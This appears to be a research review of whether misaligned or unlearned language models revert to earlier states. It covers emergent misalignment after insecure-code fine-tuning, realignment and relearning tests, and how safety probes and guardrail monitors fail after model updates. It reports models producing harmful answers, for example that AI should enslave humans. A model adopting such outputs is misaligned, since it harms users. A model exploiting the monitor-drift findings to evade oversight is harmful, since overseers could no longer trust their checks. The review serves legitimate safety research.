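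Weights that move along a helix repeatedly return to their starting position in two directions while they keep advancing in a third. Suppose the helix has a radius of 1 and advances by 3 with each turn. After half a turn, the weights are 2.5 from their starting point. After a full turn, they are back at the same point on the circle, but their distance from the start has grown to 3. If the behaviour depended only on the position on the circle, it would return completely even though the weights had moved further from the original. Yang and colleagues do not report such distances, and three directions in one layer may not represent the whole model.

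With each cycle, the model's activations for the first article varied less between different points in the cycle, so training on the other articles disturbed them less. The model therefore gradually settled into a lasting representation of the article, rather than returning each time to the one it had after first learning it.

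## Chat models that lose their alignment: whether they move back towards the base model

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text of all kinds, some of it harmful. They then align it, using instruction tuning to teach it to answer requests helpfully and safely. Later fine-tuning can bring harmful answers back, even if the new data cover only a narrow task. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that such a model partly reverts to its base model. The paper's measurements show some movement towards the base model, but they don't show that the model gets close to it, and other experiments suggest that the fine-tuning also causes changes that aren't a return to the base model.

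Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time when asked ordinary questions, for example asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so, and models trained on secure code did not show similar behaviour.

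Researchers have also trained misaligned models to behave well again, so the three checkpoints can stand for two different sequences:

| Checkpoint | When harmful behaviour returns | When alignment returns |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Base model | Chat model |
| Suppressed model | Chat model | Misaligned model |
| Relearned model | Misaligned model | Realigned model |

The first sequence fits less closely than the earlier cases, because instruction tuning teaches a model to hold a conversation as well as suppressing behaviour. A full return to the base model would also undo the conversational training.

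### Projection onto an alignment direction

Giordani compared three models with about 32 billion weights each: the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its instruction-tuned version (the instruct model), and a copy of the instruct model fine-tuned on insecure code. The method for each layer was:

1. Run the base and instruct models on the same examples of insecure code, and record the activations for the first 64 tokens of each answer. At 5,120 values per token, this gives 327,680 numbers per example.
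2. Average these numbers over all the examples, separately for each model.
3. Subtract the base model's average from the instruct model's. The result is the "alignment direction".
4. Project the activations of all three models onto this direction and average the results.

The misaligned model's projection stayed close to the instruct model's in the early layers, began to move away at about layer 30, and was closer to the base model's in the deeper layers. Giordani found a similar pattern with directions calculated from other texts, including harmful conversations, ordinary code and truthful answers to general questions. Giordani concludes that fine-tuning had eroded alignment regardless of subject.

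But the direction captures every average difference between the two models, such as tone and formatting, not just safety. The results are similar for harmless text, which may mean that the direction mostly captures differences unrelated to safety. The paper projects only the three models, so it lacks a useful control: an instruct model fine-tuned on secure code, which doesn't become misaligned. If that model's projection also moved towards the base model, the movement would be weak evidence of lost alignment.

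### How close the misaligned model gets

Even if the direction did capture alignment, a projection ignores all movement at right angles to it. Suppose that a layer has only two values, and that the models' average activations are:

| Model | Average activation | Projection | Distance from base | Distance from instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Instruct | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
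| Misaligned | (4, 12) | 4 | 12.6 | 13.4 |

The misaligned model's projection is closer to the base model's than to the instruct model's, and so is its full average activation. The second result always follows from the first, because the base and instruct averages both lie on the line of projection, so movement perpendicular to that line adds equally to the squared distance from each. However, the misaligned model is further from the base model than the instruct model was before fine-tuning. It has moved back towards the base model along the line and much further in another direction, where it could be computing something new. Averages also hide changes on individual inputs, as with mean PCA distance.

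Giordani does not report the full distance between the misaligned and base models, in either activations or weights. The misaligned model's weights are probably still closer to the instruct model's than to the base model's, because 6,000 coding examples are a small amount of training compared with instruction tuning. They must be closer if the fine-tuning moved the weights less than half as far as instruction tuning had.

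### Output probabilities, gradients and shared directions

Giordani also compared the models' predictions on nine datasets, using 400 examples from each. The log probability in the table below measures how likely a model is to produce a given answer, and a value closer to zero means the answer is more likely. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token.

| Text | Measure | Instruct | Base | Misaligned |
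|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Log probability | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 |
| | Entropy | 1.14 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Insecure code | Log probability | −105.4 | −49.7 | −18.3 |
| | Entropy | 0.65 | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Truthful answers | Log probability | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 |
| | Entropy | 1.14 | 2.19 | 1.40 |

The misaligned model's log probabilities look much more like the base model's. It gave eight of the nine datasets a higher probability than the base model did. But Giordani acknowledges that this was as true of harmless text as of harmful text. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model less likely to produce other people's answers of any kind, and fine-tuning on insecure code reversed that.

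Measured by entropy, however, the misaligned model was still closer to the instruct model than to the base model. On every dataset, its entropy had moved only 25 to 44 per cent of the way from the instruct model's to the base model's. Which model it resembles more therefore depends on which of the two measures is applied to the same predictions.

Giordani also compared what the instruct model would learn from two datasets of insecure code. The code was identical, but in one dataset the user asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Betley and colleagues had found that training on such data did not cause similar misalignment. Giordani calculated the gradient for 400 examples from each dataset, covering about 26 million weights in the last attention layer. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often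 at right angles or opposed.

However, Giordani subtracted the average gradient from each gradient before comparing them, which can make similar gradients point in opposite directions. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The result shows that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, but not that they would push its weights in opposite directions. Giordani calls this evidence circumstantial.

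In the last comparison, Giordani identified the main directions in which instruction tuning had changed the final layer's activations. The second most important direction for insecure code was very similar to the most important one for harmful conversations. This might explain why training on one affects the other, but the comparison leaves out the misaligned model, so it can't show whether that model moved back towards the base model.

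### Misalignment in models with little alignment to lose

Emergent misalignment does not seem to be only a loss of alignment, since training on insecure code also affects base models, which have little alignment to lose. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the base model that Giordani also used, on either insecure or secure code. Because the fine-tuned models answered every question with code, the researchers embedded their questions in a request for a small web application. Base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike those trained on secure code, and did so more often than instruct models trained on the same insecure code.

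The insecure code must therefore have added or strengthened something, since neither group of base models had any instruction tuning to lose. But insecure code and misalignment are hard to tell apart in this test. One answer made a web page display "join my cult", which could count as either.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They took a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on incorrect advice. Before the fine-tuning, its misalignment score was 7 per cent, all from a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training.

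They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features researchers can interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined, and artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such characters during its initial training and that narrow fine-tuning amplifies them. If so, the misaligned model would be using something from the base model more strongly than the base model normally does.

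*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests more directly whether the model merely loses its character as an assistant. When the researchers blocked a set of activation directions during fine-tuning, no misalignment appeared. These directions overlapped with the one for the default assistant (a cosine of 0.565), so the block might have worked by preserving the assistant character. But misalignment stayed at zero even when they left the overlapping part unblocked. Losing the assistant direction was therefore not enough to cause misalignment.

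Blocking the same directions in an already misaligned model reduced its misalignment only from 27.9 to 17.7 per cent, so the model also relied on other directions. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) may show a model becoming misaligned through other features when some are blocked. Its method restrains selected features in layer 20 during fine-tuning. This prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with longer training. Replacing the layer's activations with those from before fine-tuning removed it again, so the behaviour still depended on layer 20, perhaps through features that the method had not restrained.

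### Cycles of misalignment and realignment

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct would go back and forth between the same two states, which a single round of fine-tuning can't show. They trained it in three phases on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. One sequence used risky answers, then safe, then risky again, and the other used safe, then risky, then safe. They trained only LoRA adapters and saved them every five steps. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model grade them.

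Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and that the model then stayed aligned through another phase of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the realigned model could become misaligned again. They also state that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, though they don't say how many examples it then took.

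The speed of realignment is therefore weak evidence that the original aligned state was still intact and close by. Longer answers give a model more text to learn from per example, and the model may also learn to associate their style with safe advice. The researchers did not distinguish between these explanations, but either could produce fast realignment without a return to the original weights.

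Rao and colleagues also tracked how the adapter's weights moved. If v(t) stands for the weights at step t, they calculated the cosine between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

This measure is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. An earlier study had linked a spike in it to the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw a spike at about step 200 of the first phase, but no matching change in behaviour. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, with larger swings, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

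The measure compares only neighbouring checkpoints, so these swings are not evidence that the weights were returning to an earlier state. Weights that moved in a straight line would score −1 whether they kept going or came all the way back along it, except around the turn. Random steps would give values around 0, so some of the swings may reflect changes in how noisy the training was.

The researchers could use the saved adapters to check directly whether the model returned to its original weights. The adapter's correction to each weight matrix is the product of two small matrices, B and A, times a constant. If the researchers kept the same adapter throughout, this correction is the whole displacement from the original chat model, and a full return would bring it to zero. For the simplest adapter they used, the size of the correction is the length of B times the length of A, times the constant.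 The paper reports the cosines but not this size.

### Realigned models compared with the model before misalignment

Other studies compare realigned models with the original chat model, mostly by their behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1 per cent with secure code and 0.5 per cent with health advice. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

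The realigned model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on secure code reverses more of the original change, while training on another subject mainly stops the misalignment from spreading. Similarly, retraining a linear model can undo a change only where the new data overlap with the data that caused it.

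A realigned model may also appear normal only because the test questions don't resemble the data that misaligned it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On the standard questions, its rate of misaligned answers was close to zero. When they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41 per cent, compared with zero for the original model. That is only about ten answers out of 2,400, so it shows a small remaining difference at most.

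*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* examines whether models still differ from the original after their measured behaviour has returned. In one experiment, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on harmful advice and then on good advice until its misalignment rate was within three percentage points of where it began. The realigned model that had received the longest harmful training still gave each token of the harmful advice a probability about 20 per cent higher, on average, than the original model did. Models that had received more harmful training also became misaligned again faster.

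Some of the difference in probability could come from the good advice, since training on any advice may make similar text more likely. Training the original model on the good advice alone would show how much of the difference this explains. The original model was also a base model with brief instruction tuning, so it had little alignment to recover.

Repeated rounds of misalignment and realignment may leave larger lasting changes in a model than a single round. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put a Llama 3.1 chat model through five rounds and found that both processes became less effective over time and that the model's general abilities declined slightly.

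## What a return or a different solution would imply

The return of a relearned model's original weights or circuit shows that the mechanism was there all along only under assumptions that often fail. The same is true of concluding that the model learned the capability anew because they didn't come back.

### "It returned, so the mechanism had survived"

Jain and colleagues' term "revived" builds in this inference, because it implies that the capability was already there. They use it when a model performs well on the original task again after they remove the wrapper or train the model to forget it. Their formal definition is more useful, because researchers can check it without retraining. Under it, a model has a capability if a weighted sum of the activations in some layer gives the right result for every input in the relevant domain. A suppressed model can meet this definition even if its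 final answers are always wrong. Jain and colleagues could still read the original answers from the activations of their fine-tuned models.

Without such a check, a return is evidence of survival only if it would have been unlikely otherwise. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(return | mechanism survived) / P(return | mechanism erased)

and a ratio of 1 means that the return tells us nothing.

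The ratio is close to 1 if suppression hardly moved the model. Suppose suppression displaces the weights by 1, relearning moves them by 0.5, and separately trained networks are 50 apart. Even if relearning moves the model directly away from its original weights, it ends up only 1.5 from them, which would look like an almost perfect return compared with the distance between separately trained networks.

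The ratio is also low if a never-trained model would reach the same solution from the same data. If such models reached the original circuit in 16 of 20 runs, finding it in a relearned model would raise the odds of survival by a factor of at most 1.25, compared with up to 20 if they reached it in only one run of 20.

An exact return of the weights after a large displacement doesn't show that the capability survived. In the earlier linear example, relearning took the weights from (0.5, −0.5, 0) exactly back to (2, 1, 0). The suppressed model had kept only the difference between the first two weights, which is 1 and doesn't affect the answer. The answer depends on their sum, and the relearning data supplied the correct value, 3.

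### "It did not return, so the model learned the capability anew"

A relearned model can differ from the original in ways that don't matter for the task. The remaining difference may lie in directions that don't affect the outputs. Equivalent networks can also have very different weights if their neurons are reordered or rescaled. An amplified circuit, like the one in GPT-2 small, still performs the same task with the same attention heads.

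Researchers could test whether a residual matters by resetting one layer of the relearned model to its original weights. If the behaviour stays the same, that layer's residual was irrelevant. A change in behaviour would be harder to interpret, because resetting one layer can change the behaviour even when the relearned model is equivalent to the original. For example, the small network computes 6x with weights (2, 3) or (6, 1), but resetting only the first weight of the second version gives (2, 1), which computes 2x.

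A relearned model may also use a new circuit while the old one remains unused in its weights. Researchers have to look for the old circuit in the suppressed model to find out whether it survived suppression.

Finally, the model may have reconstructed the answer from related knowledge. Suppose unlearning removed a person's birth year but left their age at a dated event. Brief training might teach the model to subtract the age from the year of the event. The circuit would be new, but the information it used would already have been in the model. For anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge, this would be as serious as the survival of the original circuit.

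### Weights and circuits together

The table below combines the two comparisons. "Near" means relearning undid most of a substantial displacement, and "far" means a large residual remains.

| | Same circuit as the original | Different circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights near | Suppression is the likeliest explanation, unless never-trained models reach the same circuit. Complete erasure is unlikely. | Small changes have moved the task to other components, perhaps existing backups. The old circuit may survive unused, so erasure is unproven. Entirely fresh learning is unlikely. |
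| Weights far | The residual may be irrelevant or reflect amplification, which fits suppression. If never-trained models reach the same circuit, erasure and fresh learning fit equally well. | This is the best evidence for erasure and fresh learning, but reconstruction from related knowledge would look the same. |

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In 2024, researchers proposed a behavioural test that doesn't depend on where a model stores its knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, the answer is gone only if

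I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. After perfect unlearning, the weights would give no clue which year was right. The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess.

It is impractical to calculate this quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining:

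1. Collect facts that reveal nothing about one another, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Make the model unlearn both sets.
3. Retrain it on T.
4. Test it on V.

The relearned model depends only on the suppressed weights, T and chance. If T contains no information about V and the relearned model answers questions on V better than a model that never knew the facts, the suppressed weights must have contained information about V.

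Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for T and 157 for V, mostly with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Three of their datasets covered knowledge from initial training: dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and a filtered version of WMDP. They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, and training on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that the model lost no more than 5 per cent of its retained accuracy.

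After retraining on T, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy on V that the original model reached with the same retraining. Stronger unlearning made little difference. When RMU was strong enough to reduce retained accuracy to 25 per cent, the model recovered most of the forgotten dates.

The 88 per cent slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it doesn't allow for guessing. If the original model scored 64 per cent on questions with four options, an 88 per cent recovery would be a score of about 56. Guessing alone would score 25, so the relearned model would have recovered about 31 of the original 39 points above chance, or 80 per cent.

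The results differed for a fourth dataset, the birth years of invented people, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. Recovery was again high after RMU but below 35 per cent after the other two methods. This is close to no recovery, since guessing alone gives at least 25 per cent and a model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and so easier to remove. Tests on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from initial training.

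They also ran the test on a model in which the knowledge had certainly survived. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on T raised it to 83 per cent on V.

Failure to recover V, the facts left out of retraining, doesn't prove that they were removed. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, retraining on some might not uncover the others. The test is also unsuitable for general skills such as coding, because training on some problems helps with the rest.

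#### Objections and later results

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest that retraining data may reveal something about the test questions. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about fictional authors and tested it on other questions from the same set. Its accuracy rose significantly, even though Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented. The questions evidently contained patterns that made the right answers easier to guess.

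Deeb and Roger's never-taught model controls for this problem for the birth years. No such model was available for facts from initial training, so similar patterns could account for some of the measured recovery, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a model unlearned with RMU that scored 29.9 per cent on the WMDP biology questions and 62.4 per cent after training on five retained examples, compared with 64.4 per cent for the original. Five examples could teach a model some shortcuts, but not the answers to most of the test's more than a thousand questions.

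Feng and colleagues also found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. A model might therefore appear to have lost a fact only because researchers retrained it on text in a different format.

Later researchers have used the test to develop more robust methods. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses both the test and the birth-year data. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) filters out patterns common to many training texts, so that unlearning acts mainly on what is specific to the forgotten fact. Xiao and colleagues combined this filtering with their own method, which avoids the dominant activation directions. After retraining on T, accuracy on V was 30.9 per cent for dated events, compared with 68.4 per cent for the original model.

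That score is close to guessing, but the model may still contain the knowledge. Xiao and colleagues argue that the remaining directions hold details specific to each example. If so, changes confined to those directions could hide each fact separately, and Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail in that case.

#### What the test adds to geometry

The test can detect surviving information even if the relearned model ends far from its original weights and uses a new circuit, a result that would otherwise suggest fresh learning. It also works without the original checkpoint, provided there is a suitable never-taught control. But it can't show whether the original mechanism survived, because a model could store the same information in another form. Checking that still requires comparing weights and circuits.

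### Whether tools fitted to the original still work

Researchers often study or monitor a model with tools fitted to one checkpoint. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's activations. A steering vector is added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. If a relearned model had returned exactly to the original, the original's probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders would work as before. But tools that still work are weak evidence of a return, because they often work on ordinary fine-tuned versions too.

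#### Probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of the tests after fine-tuning with LoRA or a similar method, but in only 1 to 3 per cent after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between refusal training and quantization.

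The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Large drops occurred in 57 per cent of tests for personal information, but in only 8 per cent of tests for a probe that distinguished unsafe requests from similar-sounding safe ones.

Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and these probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. The updated models therefore still encoded the information, but in a different direction from the one the old probes used. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels, by learning a map from the updated activations back to the original ones. This recovered at least half the lost AUC in all 111 cases that needed repair.

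If a probe trained on the original model fails on the relearned model, that is poor evidence that the original representation is gone. Researchers should first check whether a new probe fitted to the relearned model succeeds.

The angle between old and new directions is also an unreliable guide to whether old probes will still work. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied probes from four base models to their chat versions and to distilled versions trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. If the rotation alone weakened the probes, a 30-degree turn would be expected to preserve 87 per cent of the separation between the two kinds of request. On the distilled models,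 the probes preserved 88 to 98 per cent. A probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so much of a rotation can leave its output unchanged.

In the reasoning models, directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated about as much as those for safety. A relearned model's representation of a forgotten capability might also rotate just because training on any data moves most directions.

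A probe can fail in practice even when its AUC is stable, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and then updated the underlying models. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, while AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main tests. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce this rise. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine tests of the study's first phase. A relearned model that passes an AUC check could need the same adjustment.

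#### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Steering vectors seem to transfer less completely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors trained to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. When these vectors were moved from chat models to the corresponding base models, they gave 28 to 38 per cent of the improvement that the base models got from their own vectors. Unlike a probe, a steering vector tests whether the model still uses a direction in the same way. A steering vector that worked as well on the relearned model as on the original would therefore be better evidence of a return than a probe that did.

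Tsatsos summarizes two earlier studies of sparse autoencoders. Kissane and colleagues replaced activations in a chat version of Mistral-7B with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on the base model. The chat model kept 98.85 per cent of its performance on a measure of text prediction, compared with 99.01 per cent when the autoencoder was trained on the chat model itself. With Gemma v1 2B, however, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues found reconstructions 7 to 8 per cent worse across several model pairs. The old features were still relevant but were active in different patterns.

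Good reconstruction doesn't show that features have kept their original roles. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) finds that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of features. An average over all features could easily miss a similar change in a relearned model.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps the original model's autoencoder fixed and treats any change in its features as a real change in the model. That is reasonable, but the model can also change when those features don't. The autoencoder can describe activations only with features it has already learned, so anything new may end up in the reconstruction error. Researchers should check that error before concluding that a relearned model's features have returned.

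### Small drift as evidence of failed unlearning

An unlearned model whose activations have barely moved may seem to have forgotten nothing. Whether this is a fair conclusion depends on how much the activations would differ if the model had never seen the data. *Erased, but Not Gone* provides a baseline from ten image classifiers trained without one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows how similar their activations were, on average, to those of the original model and of another classifier trained without the class:

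| Model compared with the ten classifiers | CKA on the forgotten class | CKA on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Another model trained without the class | 0.800 | 0.926 |

On the other classes, the original model was almost as similar to the ten classifiers as the other retrained model was, so little drift is expected there and is not evidence against unlearning. On the forgotten class the gap was much larger, so if an unlearned model stayed close to the original, that would be reason to doubt the unlearning. But this experiment removed a tenth of the classes, and removing a single fact might change the activations so little that small drift would be uninformative even on the forgotten material.

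Low similarity to the retrained models doesn't show that knowledge has survived, either. Models unlearned with Amnesiac had a CKA of only 0.087 with the retrained models on the forgotten class, yet they failed to relearn that class from five pictures in all three runs. Models unlearned with POUR-D were much more similar, at 0.630, but in two of three runs they relearned the class within 16 epochs, while the retrained models took at least 44.

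Large drift does not prove success. Using new probes, Duan found most of the information intact after fine-tuning had moved it. Where the changes occur can also matter more than their size. *RepSelect* (2026) finds the same pattern in Qwen3.5-9B that Xiao and colleagues saw in Llama-3.1-8B. Changes along the high-variance directions seemed to cause more forgetting at first, but relearning reversed them more easily.
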